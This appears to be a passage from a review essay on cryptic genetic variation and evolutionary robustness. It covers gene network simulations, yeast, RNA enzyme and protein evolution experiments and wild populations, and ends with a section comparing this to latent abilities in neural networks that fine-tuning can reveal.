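The high mutation rate makes selection for robustness much stronger than it would be in many real populations. At the start, 27 percent of mutations in the most densely connected networks prevented development from settling, but after 400 generations only 5 percent did. With a mutation in one offspring in ten, new mutations therefore killed about 2.7 percent of offspring at first and 0.5 percent later. This advantage of about 2 percent is well above the roughly 0.2 percent below which drift overwhelms selection in a population of 500. If ten genes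 together mutated at a rate of 0.0002, as in the earlier calculation for genetic buffering, the advantage would be about 1 in 23,000, and only a large population could respond to it. Recombination can also produce unstable offspring, which might strengthen selection, but Wagner found that removing recombination between genes made no appreciable difference.

### What happens when a network loses a gene

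*Evolutionary capacitance as a general feature of complex gene networks* (Bergman and Siegal, 2003) tested whether losing an arbitrary gene would release hidden variation. Bergman and Siegal evolved 100 populations under strong selection for the founder's phenotype, until nearly all individuals in a population looked the same. They then deleted each of the ten genes in turn from all 500 individuals, by setting the gene's row and column in the matrix to 0. Of the 1,000 comparisons, only 4 showed more variation with the gene than without it.

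Selection had already removed nearly all the variation that was visible with the genes present. By Hermisson and Wagner's argument, the rise in visible variation without those genes need not mean that the networks had become less robust.

A second test avoids most of this problem. Bergman and Siegal took single networks and varied the pattern of activity from which development started, as a stand-in for environmental accidents. They then compared each network with a version that lacked one gene:

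| Networks | More variable without the gene | More variable with the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, before evolution | 434 of 500 | 66 of 500 |
| Evolved descendants | 479 of 500 | 21 of 500 |

Each comparison involves one genotype, so selection among genotypes can't have hidden any variation in it. Deleting a gene usually made a network more sensitive to disturbance even before the population had evolved, although the founders had to reach a steady state with all their genes to be included.

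Bergman and Siegal also tested whether losing genes can speed up adaptation. They changed the best phenotype by reversing three of the ten genes, and counted how many generations populations took to reach the new one. In half of the simulations, mutations could delete genes and, more rarely, restore them.

| When the best phenotype changed | With deletions | Without deletions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
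| After 400 generations | 314 | 391 | 77 (P = 0.003) |
| Immediately | 379 | 461 | 82 (P = 0.066) |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, so they suggest that deletions may speed up adaptation only after hidden variation has accumulated. But the two differences are almost the same size, and the second is just less certain, so the figures aren't evidence that accumulated variation made deletions more useful. A deletion also changes up to 19 entries of the matrix at once, so populations with deletions might have adapted faster only because larger mutations were available to them.

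### A search through yeast genes

Bergman and Siegal found some support in existing data on yeast. Gene activity varied more across 53 strains that each lacked a gene than across 63 samples of normal yeast, even in genes that the deleted genes didn't appear to control. However, they compared many different strains with repeated samples of one, so small direct effects of each deletion could explain the result.

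Levy and Siegal (2008), in *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, had a better test because they looked at variation within each strain. They used measurements of about 200 cells from each of 4,718 yeast strains, each missing one nonessential gene. The cells of a strain were almost genetically identical and grew in the same conditions, so most differences between them should come from chance events. The data covered 220 traits, such as cell size and the position of the nucleus. After combining traits that carried much the same information, Levy and Siegal scored each strain on the half of the remaining traits in which it varied most. Losing any one of 502 genes seemed to increase variation, and they estimated that about 333 of these effects were real.

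New mutations might also make the cells of a strain differ. Levy and Siegal therefore remade 50 of the most variable strains and 50 controls, and measured them after only about 50 generations. The variable strains were still clearly more variable than the controls. One exception was a strain without *RAD27*, a gene whose loss greatly increases mutation, and its earlier variability may well have come from new mutations. About a quarter of the 502 genes help keep chromosomes stable, so their loss could also cause genetic changes. But having many chromosome rearrangements was neither necessary nor sufficient for a strain to be variable.

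The search confirms that Hsp90 is one of many candidate buffers. But the 333 genes are only 7 percent of those tested, whereas in the simulations nearly every deletion increased variation. One likely reason is that yeast has thousands of genes, so losing one disturbs a much smaller part of the network than losing one of ten in a simulated network. Another is that Levy and Siegal's method counted only genes that affected many traits.

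The genes they found tended to be well connected. The list included nearly 60 percent of the genes that have more than 100 known partners whose loss is fatal when combined with their own. Neither of yeast's two Hsp90 genes was on the list, but this is weak evidence about Hsp90 itself, because a strain that lacks one of the genes can still make the protein from the other.

Most of the deletions were mild enough to persist for some time. About 79 percent of the listed strains grew at more than 80 percent of the normal rate, and 124 grew faster than normal. Levy and Siegal suggest that a broken copy of such a gene could persist in cells where an intact copy masks it. Harsh conditions make yeast produce spores with only one copy of each gene, so some of the resulting cells would lack the buffer just when unusual traits might help.

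This remains a hypothesis, because the search could not detect hidden genetic differences, and a protein such as H2A.Z can limit chance variation without protecting against new mutations in general.

### Why noise and mutations have similar effects in the models

In the simulations, by contrast, the two kinds of robustness usually go together. Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007), in *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, studied networks of 20 genes that had to produce a particular phenotype. Networks that tolerated more changes to their connections were more likely to tolerate a change in one gene's starting activity (correlation 0.70). Kaneko (2011), in *Proportionality between variances in gene expression induced by noise and mutation*, found that robustness to mutations evolved when gene activity was noisy enough.

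In *How is gene-regulatory evolution affected by cell-to-cell variability?*, Estrella Dzib and Holehouse (2026) offer an explanation. They multiplied each entry of an individual's matrix by a random number that averaged 1 and was not inherited. Robustness to mutations evolved with or without this noise, but the noise generally increased it. The noise also increased what they call alignment, the degree to which connections push genes towards their best state.

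Suppose ten equally strong connections act on a gene that should be on. If six activate it and four repress it, the total is +2, and reversing one of the six brings the total to 0. If all ten activate it, the total is +10, and the gene stays on even after four of them reverse. The effect is the same whether noise or a mutation weakens a connection. Recombination also preserves alignment, because an offspring that takes its rows from two well-aligned parents is well aligned too.

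The example also suggests why H2A.Z doesn't fit the pattern. In this model, noise and mutations both change the same matrix. In a cell, some noise may affect processes that few mutations affect, so a protein could protect against that noise without protecting against mutations.

Populations can move gradually from fragile networks to robust ones, even though networks that produce the required phenotype are rare. Ciliberti and colleagues found that fewer than one in 100 million random networks of 20 genes produced it. But nearly all the networks that do so appear to be connected by single changes that preserve the phenotype. For one kind of network with five genes, the team counted 37,338 successful networks among 63 million, and a random walk restricted to these phenotype-preserving changes reached every one.

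### Where robustness does not evolve

The steep curve in Siegal and Bergman's model makes genes either on or off, but many real genes have to be active at an intermediate level. In *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks*, Rünneburger and Le Rouzic (2016) used a gentler curve that allows activity levels between 0 and 1. They simulated networks of six genes for 10,000 generations, with selection keeping two of the genes at 0.5.

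Those two genes never became robust. A single mutation typically changed their activity by about 0.08, compared with 0.004 for the four genes that were free to vary. When selection instead favoured full activity in one gene and none in the other, both became very robust. A gene that should be fully on can accumulate more activators than it needs, so losing one makes little difference. If the best level is 0.5, extra activators would push the gene past it.

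Rünneburger and Le Rouzic identify one other route to robustness. Genes that are not under selection can lose their influence on those that are, leaving fewer places where a mutation can do harm. Selection that held all six genes at intermediate levels blocked both routes, and hardly any robustness evolved.

They also ran simulations with selection for stability but no preferred phenotype. Robustness evolved, as it had in Siegal and Bergman's simulations, but largely because the networks evolved towards a state in which genes repressed one another and activity was low. Requiring two genes to stay at 0.5 reduced the robustness. Selection for stability alone can therefore produce robust networks with little gene activity, and it may not protect a useful phenotype equally well.

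The effect of connectivity is also uncertain. Siegal and Bergman compared networks with 14, 40 or 75 percent of possible connections, and the densest evolved the most robustness. Rünneburger and Le Rouzic found that connectivity had only a limited effect, much smaller than that of the rate and size of mutations. Real genes average about two regulators, but genes in the densest ten-gene networks had seven or eight. The sparsest networks were more realistic, with one or two regulators per gene, and evolved the least robustness. *On the contributions of topological features to transcriptional regulatory network robustness* attributes most of the robustness of gene networks in yeast and the bacterium *Escherichia coli* to sparse connections among the genes that regulate others.

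### Responses to a new environment

Some biologists think that evolution often begins with a change in the environment that induces a new trait, which selection on genes then stabilizes and refines. Ng and Kinjo call this plasticity-led evolution and review attempts to study it with models based on Wagner's. Many of these models represent the environment by the pattern of gene activity from which development starts.

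*Phenotypic robustness can increase phenotypic variability after non-genetic perturbations* (2010) used populations of 200 networks under strong selection for one phenotype. According to Ng and Kinjo's summary, populations that were more robust to mutations contained more genotypes, and their phenotypes became more varied after a large change in the starting pattern.

Plasticity-led evolution assumes that the phenotypes revealed by new conditions are generally useful, and Ng and Kinjo know of no study that has confirmed this. Most of the models can't be used to test it, because the environment's effect on development is set independently of the phenotype the environment favours, so a response can be useful only by luck.

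### Decisive inputs in models of real networks

Simulated evolution starts from random networks, but biologists have also built models of particular networks from experimental evidence. Many of these are Boolean networks, in which each gene is on or off and follows a logical rule. A rule is canalizing if one input can determine the gene's state regardless of the other inputs. For example, a gene might be on if A is on, or if B and C are both on. If A is on, the states of B and C don't matter.

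The 2025 survey *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* reports that nearly all the rules in published models built by experts are canalizing, although such rules become very rare among random ones as the number of inputs grows. Canalizing rules also make networks more stable, with fewer and shorter cycles. However, some modellers assumed canalizing rules when they had too little data to infer the rules directly, which would exaggerate how common they are and weaken the models as evidence that real gene networks are unusually robust.

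The finding doesn't directly support Siegal and Bergman's explanation either. In their model, reversing all of a gene's inputs reverses its activity. If turning input A on were enough to switch a gene on, turning A off would be enough to switch the gene off, and the other inputs would never matter. The model therefore has no canalizing rules except for genes that in effect depend on a single regulator. Its robustness has to come from several regulators acting together, as in the alignment example. The survey also counts this as a form of canalization, but a different one from the decisive single inputs common in the published models.

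### Networks that never settle

The assumption that matters most is that an individual dies if its gene activity never settles. Pinho, Borenstein and Feldman (2012), in *Most Networks in Wagner's Model Are Cycling*, simulated millions of random networks and found that most end in a repeating cycle, so a simulation that accepts only founders that settle starts from an unusual sample. Dense networks settle even less often than sparse ones, so Siegal and Bergman's densest founders were probably the most unusual. Pinho and colleagues also found that more networks settle if the model represents an inactive gene by 0 instead of −1, a choice with no obvious biological meaning.

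Some cycles exist only because the model updates all genes at once. If two genes activate each other and only one is on, they swap states at every step. If they update one at a time, they soon end up both on or both off. This artefact doesn't seem to explain the evolution of robustness, because Estrella Dzib and Holehouse obtained similar results when genes updated separately. Other cycles are real and necessary, such as those that control cell division or daily rhythms, but in the standard model, a cell that had them would die.

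Some later models make instability nearly fatal rather than strictly fatal. Estrella Dzib and Holehouse gave unstable networks a fitness of about 0.00005, and Rünneburger and Le Rouzic's penalty left clearly unstable ones with less than 1 percent of normal fitness. These results offer little evidence about what would happen if instability were only a mild disadvantage. If unstable networks survived and reproduced normally in Siegal and Bergman's simulations without a preferred phenotype, no selection would remain to produce robustness.

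Selection for something other than a steady state might have the same effect, however. Ng and Kinjo cite a 2016 study by Espinosa-Soto in which robustness to mutations evolved under selection for patterns of activity that keep changing. *Emergence of cooperative bistability and robustness of gene regulatory networks* reports that selection for high fitness produced networks that had two stable states and were robust to noise, although fitness did not depend on this robustness. If mutations can destroy a property an organism needs, lineages in which they seldom do so will leave more descendants. Robustness can then evolve as a by-product of selection for that property, but only if harmful mutations are common enough for the difference to matter.

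## Evolving molecules and wild populations: whether hidden variation speeds adaptation

Hidden variation can speed up adaptation. The clearest demonstrations come from experiments in which researchers let RNA molecules or proteins accumulate mutations while performing one task, then select them for another. In wild animals, heritable differences sometimes increase under unusual conditions, but there is little evidence that this has helped a natural population adapt.

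### An RNA enzyme with a new substrate

Some RNA molecules are enzymes that cut and join other RNA. They suit this kind of experiment because one molecule carries both the genotype (its sequence) and the phenotype (its activity). In *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011) used one from the bacterium *Azoarcus*. It still works at 80°C, so they expected it to tolerate many mutations.

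The team first evolved two lines of RNA molecules, A and B, for ten generations. Copying errors added about one mutation per molecule in each generation, and the team kept only molecules that could still react with their usual substrate. Molecules in line B had to do so in the presence of a chemical that destabilizes RNA. By the end, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled molecules were free of mutations, but neither line had become measurably better or worse at its task.

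The team then changed the substrate so that the bond the enzyme attacks contained sulphur. The original enzyme handles this version less efficiently. They started one new line each from A, B and the original population, with about 10 trillion molecules per line, and cut the mutation rate to about one mutation per six molecules. All three lines improved over eight generations. By generation 5, activity had risen by an average of 19.5 percent per generation in the line from A, 15.5 percent in the line from B and 2.5 percent in the line from the original population.

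The lines with a store of hidden variants had therefore adapted about eight and six times as fast as the line without one. Harrisson, Pavlova and colleagues (2014), in *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations*, cite the sixfold figure as evidence that cryptic variation lets populations adapt faster. But the gap was widest in generation 5, and only one line lacked a store. The experiment is good evidence of a large advantage, though a repeat could easily give a different multiple.

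Sequencing showed that much of the advantage in the line from B came from a combination of four mutations, called Azo\*, that more than doubled the rate of the reaction with the new substrate. In this line, 23 percent of the molecules had all four mutations by generation 8, compared with 0.2 percent in the line without a store. The team did not detect the full combination in A or B before the switch, but many molecules in B already had two or three of the four. In the first generation of the line without a store, no sampled molecule had three, and fewer than 1 percent had two.

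So the hidden variation had spread the population over many sequences, none of them a finished solution but some only a mutation or two away from a good one. Draghi and colleagues' model predicts this kind of benefit, because in it neutral mutations change what later mutations can produce.

One of the four mutations was not fully hidden, since by itself it cut activity on the usual substrate by 33 percent. And in the line from A, which adapted fastest, the most successful genotype was one other than Azo\*. It worked only when mixed with active enzymes, probably by forming complexes with them. Azo\* spread in that line too, but only from 1.1 to 8 percent.

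### Yellow proteins that turned green

In 2019, Jia Zheng, Joshua Payne and Andreas Wagner used the same design with a protein in living bacteria. They let a yellow fluorescent protein accumulate mutations in *Escherichia coli* while selecting for yellow fluorescence, and then selected for green. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, report that these populations evolved the new colour faster and reached higher fitness than populations without the earlier mutations. Populations without this hidden variation tended to converge on the same few mutations, whereas those with it ended up with different ones, depending on which hidden mutations they had.

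The explanation involves the order in which mutations can occur. Suppose mutation X makes the protein greener, but the protein can't fold with X unless it already has mutation Y, and Y alone makes it slightly dimmer. Under strong selection for green, neither mutation can easily spread first. But if Y has already become fairly common in a population that only had to stay yellow, the population has in effect crossed part of a fitness valley, and X is useful as soon as it occurs. Zheng and colleagues found that stored mutations, some of them harmful rather than neutral, removed constraints of this kind.

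Li and colleagues conclude that robustness and adaptability are closely linked, but other work with fluorescent proteins suggests a looser relationship. *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* examined Susumu Ohno's proposal that duplicating a gene promotes innovation because one copy can change while the other does the original job. Bacteria with two copies of a fluorescent protein gene tolerated mutations better and accumulated more of them than bacteria with one copy, but they did not evolve green fluorescence significantly faster. In many cases, mutations disabled one copy before it could become useful. With three replicates, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage, but it shows that accumulating more mutations need not speed evolution much. A spare copy may protect too well, since it lets bacteria keep mutations that disable the protein.

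The strength of selection in the first stage also matters. In a later experiment, Zheng, Wagner and a colleague put yellow proteins under strong, weak or no selection before selecting for green. According to Li and colleagues, the strongly selected proteins folded better and tolerated mutations better, which let them evolve the new colour more quickly. Because strong selection should leave fewer hidden variants than weak selection, the advantage probably came more from these traits than from the amount of hidden variation.

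### Adding a chaperone

If stable proteins can tolerate more mutations, a chaperone that helps unstable ones fold should have a similar effect. In *Chaperonin overexpression promotes genetic variation and enzyme evolution*, Tokuriki and Tawfik (2009) tested this with the bacterial chaperone GroEL and its partner GroES. They let four enzymes accumulate mutations in *E. coli*, with and without large amounts of the chaperone. The extra chaperone doubled the number of accumulated mutations and helped enzymes fold despite mutations in their cores. The Weizmann Institute's *Picking Up Speed* adds that it rescued about a third of the mutated proteins that would otherwise have failed, and that the enzymes acquired new functions faster.

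This is direct evidence that a chaperone can buffer new mutations and speed up adaptation. But under the capacitor hypothesis, a population benefits when its chaperone is in short supply, and these enzymes benefited from extra chaperone. *In vivo client proteins of the chaperonin GroEL-GroES* notes that the evolved enzymes became prone to clumping and dependent on the chaperone. A later shortage would probably disable them rather than reveal useful variation.

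Newer experiments have found that chaperones can also help adaptation without hiding genetic variation. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chaperonin recognition of protein dynamics drives drug resistance*, evolved *E. coli* for 200 to 300 generations under rising doses of the antibiotic trimethoprim, which blocks the enzyme DHFR. Bacteria with extra GroEL/GroES acquired a wider range of mutations in and around the DHFR gene. One of these mutations, M20I, was puzzling because bacteria carrying it could withstand 2.5 times as much trimethoprim, even though the altered enzyme folded normally and still bound the drug tightly.

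The chaperone GroEL/GroES was responsible for the resistance. M20I makes a loop of the enzyme flip open occasionally, which lets GroEL/GroES bind the enzyme, unfold it and refold it without the drug. The resistance disappeared when the team reduced the chaperone and doubled when they added more, so GroEL/GroES potentiates this mutation. Because the antibiotic was present from the start, Liu and colleagues' experiment can't measure the benefit of hidden variation that had built up beforehand.

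The yeast experiment on Gim3 by Tawfeeq and colleagues comes closer to the right order, because the mutations arose before the yeast were exposed to fluconazole. They arose only shortly before, however, so selection had little time to sort them. Several of the mutants that relied on Gim3 had changes in *ERG3*, which was also mutated in the Hsp90-dependent resistant yeast of Cowen and Lindquist. When the drug dose rose gradually instead, yeast became resistant through another gene, and their resistance did not depend on Hsp90. Whether a chaperone matters to adaptation may therefore depend on how suddenly the environment changes.

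### Heritable differences in wild populations

Natural evolution also produces proteins that differ in how well they can adapt. Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, took four related bacterial enzymes and evolved each towards the same new function. One that initially performed the function poorly ended up at a significantly higher level than the others, a potential that was hidden until selection began. But these enzymes were separate natural versions of a protein, so selection could not have chosen among them as it could among variants in one population.

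To study variation within wild populations, researchers usually raise families in a familiar and an unfamiliar environment and compare how much the families differ in each. Ledón-Rettig, Pfennig and colleagues describe such a study in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Natural Populations*. It examined sticklebacks, small fish that have repeatedly colonized freshwater lakes from the sea and evolved smaller bodies there. Marine sticklebacks raised in low-salt water showed high genetic variance in body size. The researchers speculated that this variation had allowed the smaller lake fish to evolve.

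Spadefoot toads are the other well-known case. Tadpoles of the genus *Spea* can develop into carnivores with large jaw muscles and short guts, which specialize in eating shrimp. Tadpoles of the related genus *Scaphiopus* can't, and they rarely eat shrimp in nature. When researchers fed them shrimp, their feeding traits showed more genetic variance than on their usual diet of detritus. Perhaps the ancestors of *Spea* had similar hidden genetic differences, and the carnivore form evolved through selection on them.

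Terry, Nesta and colleagues (2026) found in *Competition's Role in Shaping Cryptic Genetic Variation* that the effect depends on crowding. They collected eight clutches of *Scaphiopus* eggs in Indiana and raised siblings in small containers, three or eight in each, on either shrimp or fish pellets that stood in for detritus. The table gives the estimated heritability of each trait, which is the share of its variation due to genetic differences.

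| Trait | Uncrowded, detritus | Uncrowded, shrimp | Crowded, detritus | Crowded, shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body length | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Gut length | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Jaw muscle area | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Tail depth | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

For the first three traits, shrimp raised heritability among crowded tadpoles and lowered it among uncrowded ones. Terry and colleagues point out that *Spea* tadpoles tend to become carnivores in ponds that are both crowded and rich in shrimp. If the ancestors of *Spea* responded as *Scaphiopus* does now, the carnivorous form would have evolved fastest in those ponds.

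The numbers behind that match are less reliable than they look. All eight differences between diets are highly significant, even the one between 0.06 and 0.05, because the test compared 10,000 computer-generated estimates per treatment, all derived from the same eight clutches. The test is therefore a poor guide to whether other clutches would show the same pattern. Clutches can also differ in egg quality, which may matter more to tadpoles under stress and would look like a genetic difference in this design.

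### Why more variance is weak evidence

A rise in variance may only be an effect of scale. Suppose three families of tadpoles average 9, 10 and 11 mm in one pond, and every family grows 50 percent longer in another. The averages are then 13.5, 15 and 16.5 mm, and the variance among families is 2.25 times as large, although no hidden difference has appeared. One remedy is to divide by the mean, as in the coefficient of additive genetic variation,

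$$CV_A = \frac{\sqrt{V_A}}{\bar{x}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the trait. This is the same in both ponds if the additive genetic variance, $V_A$, grows in proportion to the variance among families.

Heritability has a different problem because it measures genetic variance as a share of total variance. If the genetic variance is 1 and all other variance is 3, heritability is 0.25. If the other variance falls to 1, heritability doubles to 0.5 even though the genetic variance hasn't changed. Harrisson and colleagues therefore warn that heritability may have little to do with how fast a natural population can evolve. Terry and colleagues calculated coefficients of genetic variation as well, but based their main conclusions on heritability.

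Variance also doesn't always rise in unusual conditions, and researchers can interpret a fall to fit the theory. Ledón-Rettig and colleagues discuss toad eggs that differed less in hatching rate when a water mould infected them. The researchers concluded that infection was the usual condition, so selection had already removed the variation. They had independent evidence that infected clutches were common at the site. Without such evidence, researchers could count almost any change in variance as support for the theory.

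Even a real increase in variation may do harm, because relaxed selection lets damaging variants accumulate along with useful ones. In the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, males are very rare, and genes active only in males have collected so many mutations that males mate poorly compared with those of related species. Ledón-Rettig and colleagues also cite wild radishes, fruit flies and water fleas in which mutations that accumulated in easy conditions reduced fitness under stress. They expect the balance between useful and harmful variants to depend on a population's size and how often it has experienced the conditions that reveal them, but the field studies they review each covered a single population.

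Another weakness is that these studies measure families without identifying the alleles that make them differ, so they can miss the alleles' other effects. In *C. elegans*, by contrast, *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* traced a hidden difference in the development of the egg-laying organ to a variant of the gene *nath-10*. The variant also affects sperm number and the rate of egg laying, and it gives worms a strong competitive advantage in the laboratory, which is probably why it became common. Hidden variation can therefore build up as a side effect of selection on other traits.

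### From "can help" to "has helped"

The molecular experiments establish that stored variation can speed up adaptation, because researchers controlled each population's history and compared it with a population that had no stored variation. They could also read the sequences before and after the task changed. The wild studies lack both advantages because the adaptation happened long ago, and today's marine sticklebacks and *Scaphiopus* tadpoles stand in for ancestors that nobody can test. The cavefish and flour beetle studies have much the same limitation. Results from single molecules don't necessarily apply to wild populations, and Li and colleagues caution that a genotype that works in a simplified laboratory assay may be out of reach or at a disadvantage in nature.

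Sticklebacks could in principle supply the missing evidence. Researchers would need to find the alleles that make lake fish small and show that these alleles are old, occur in marine sticklebacks, and have little effect on body size in salt water but a clear effect in fresh water. They would also need to rule out that the alleles spread in the lakes because of their effects on another trait.

Such a finding would still not mean that a capacitor had evolved to supply the variation. The RNA enzyme and the yellow protein built up hidden variation without a dedicated capacitor, simply because they tolerated mutations. That variation became useful when the enzyme was given a new substrate and the protein was selected for a new colour. GroEL/GroES did increase the hidden variation in Tokuriki and Tawfik's experiment, but, as with Hsp90, its routine role in helping proteins fold is enough to explain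 why cells have it.

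## Neural network experiments: differences and behaviours that stay hidden until training or inputs change

Neural networks trained in the same way can behave alike on ordinary tests and very differently on unusual ones. A little further training can also change a network's behaviour by more than that training could plausibly have taught it. The training may have released an ability the network had already learned, or it may have taught a new one. Experiments distinguish these explanations best when they include a control network that never learned the ability, use rewards that contain no information about the right answer, or change the behaviour without any training.

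Most of the networks in these experiments are language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text, which sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller or narrower set of data or rewards. A latent capability is an ability that the weights already support but the model doesn't usually show.

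### Networks that differ only on unusual inputs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and training examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

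On new examples of the usual kind, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The team then used a test on which a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to classify a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that relies on the shortcut will classify it as if it does. Guessing would score 50 percent.

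| Sentences that defeat the shortcut | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The copies had learned different things from the same data, but their ordinary scores barely showed it. The differences were clearer in their individual answers. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 ordinary examples right and the same 526 wrong. On the remaining 28 percent, some copies were right and others wrong.

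Some variation between copies is noise from the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on another task. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of the true differences between copies was only 0.21 points. This kind of noise can't explain the standard deviation of 17 points in the scores on swapped sentences, because even a test of just 100 questions would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points by chance.

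Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. If each set of weights is a position in a landscape, the loss is the height at that position. Later work found, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), that the copies that used sentence structure and those that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins of this landscape.

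D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar differences in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 from different random starting points, and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from the same pretrained weights. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

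| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

A copy's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its performance on altered photographs. The same problem affected a system that detects eye disease in retinal images. Ten copies of it differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of such images didn't easily explain the larger spread.

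D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary data. They distinguish this from cases where the training data favour a shortcut outright. All the copies should then fail alike, much as the BERT copies did on passive sentences.

These experiments separate release from new learning, because testing a network doesn't change its weights. Whatever an unusual input reveals must already have been there. But the BERT and BiT copies started from the same pretrained weights, so the differences between them arose during fine-tuning.

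### Fine-tuning that masks or reuses an ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, investigated whether fine-tuning removes an ability or only hides it. They trained a small network to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar. In one version, 99.9 percent of the counting exercises were for the letter a and 0.1 percent were for b. They then fine-tuned the network to count b, using strings in which b occurred exactly once more than a. The network could therefore get the right answer by counting a and adding 1.

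After this fine-tuning, the network counted b well only in strings that followed the pattern, and it became much worse at counting a. But when the team deleted 5 to 15 neurons, it could count a again. The team calls a small addition like this from fine-tuning a wrapper, because it changes how the network uses an ability without destroying it. The recovery is good evidence that the ability was masked, since deleting neurons is very unlikely to teach a network to count. The team used the original counting task to choose which neurons to delete, but choosing so few adds little information.

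The team also tried "reverse fine-tuning", which trains the network on its original task again. The network recovered the ability to count a within 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 steps if b had been rare. A comparison network that had first learned to count b needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a, so the network pretrained with rare b had a modest advantage.

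Another experiment used language models that write children's stories. The team took models that could write plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model whose pretraining data contained no stories with twists. Several of the fine-tuned models still wrote many twists before the retraining began, so the fairest comparison is between the control and the two that started at the same level. Those two differed from each other in the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights.

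| Stories with a twist after retraining for | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists, first learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists, second learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never pretrained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

This design comes closest to separating release from new learning. All three models behaved alike at first, but those that had once learned to write twists recovered faster. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, so only the early difference in speed is evidence of a hidden ability. The percentages are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. The loss is probably more reliable. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models, to a level that the controls never reached.

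Researchers can create the same kind of control in larger models by removing a subject from the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that this makes open-weight models resistant to tampering, including attempts to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Researchers can fine-tune such a model to measure how much training it takes to teach an ability from scratch. If an ordinary model that doesn't display the ability needs far less training to display it, it probably kept most of what it needed from pretraining.

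Another approach is to look for the same mechanism before and after fine-tuning. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B, a language model, keeps track of objects. Given a text that places an apple in box F, a computer in box Q and so on, the model has to complete "Box F contains the". The team identified a circuit of 72 attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another. They tested the circuit alone by replacing the output of every other head with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model:

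| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing further | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Fine-tuning on arithmetic improved the tracking of objects in boxes, although the training involved no boxes. The original 72 heads account for part of the improvement, since on their own they do better in the arithmetic models than all of Llama-7B does. Transferring their activity from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B also improved its answers. But the 72 heads alone reach only 72 or 73 percent accuracy in the arithmetic models. A direct search of those models found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones.

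Fine-tuning therefore strengthened an existing mechanism and added to it. We can't tell from the study whether the extra heads already did something similar in Llama-7B. Before fine-tuning, Llama-7B answered two thirds of the questions correctly, compared with the 14 percent expected from guessing, so the ability was not hidden to begin with.

### Training with random rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now a common way to improve models at mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already seen a lot of mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. It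 scored 49.4 percent before this training.

| Answers that earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

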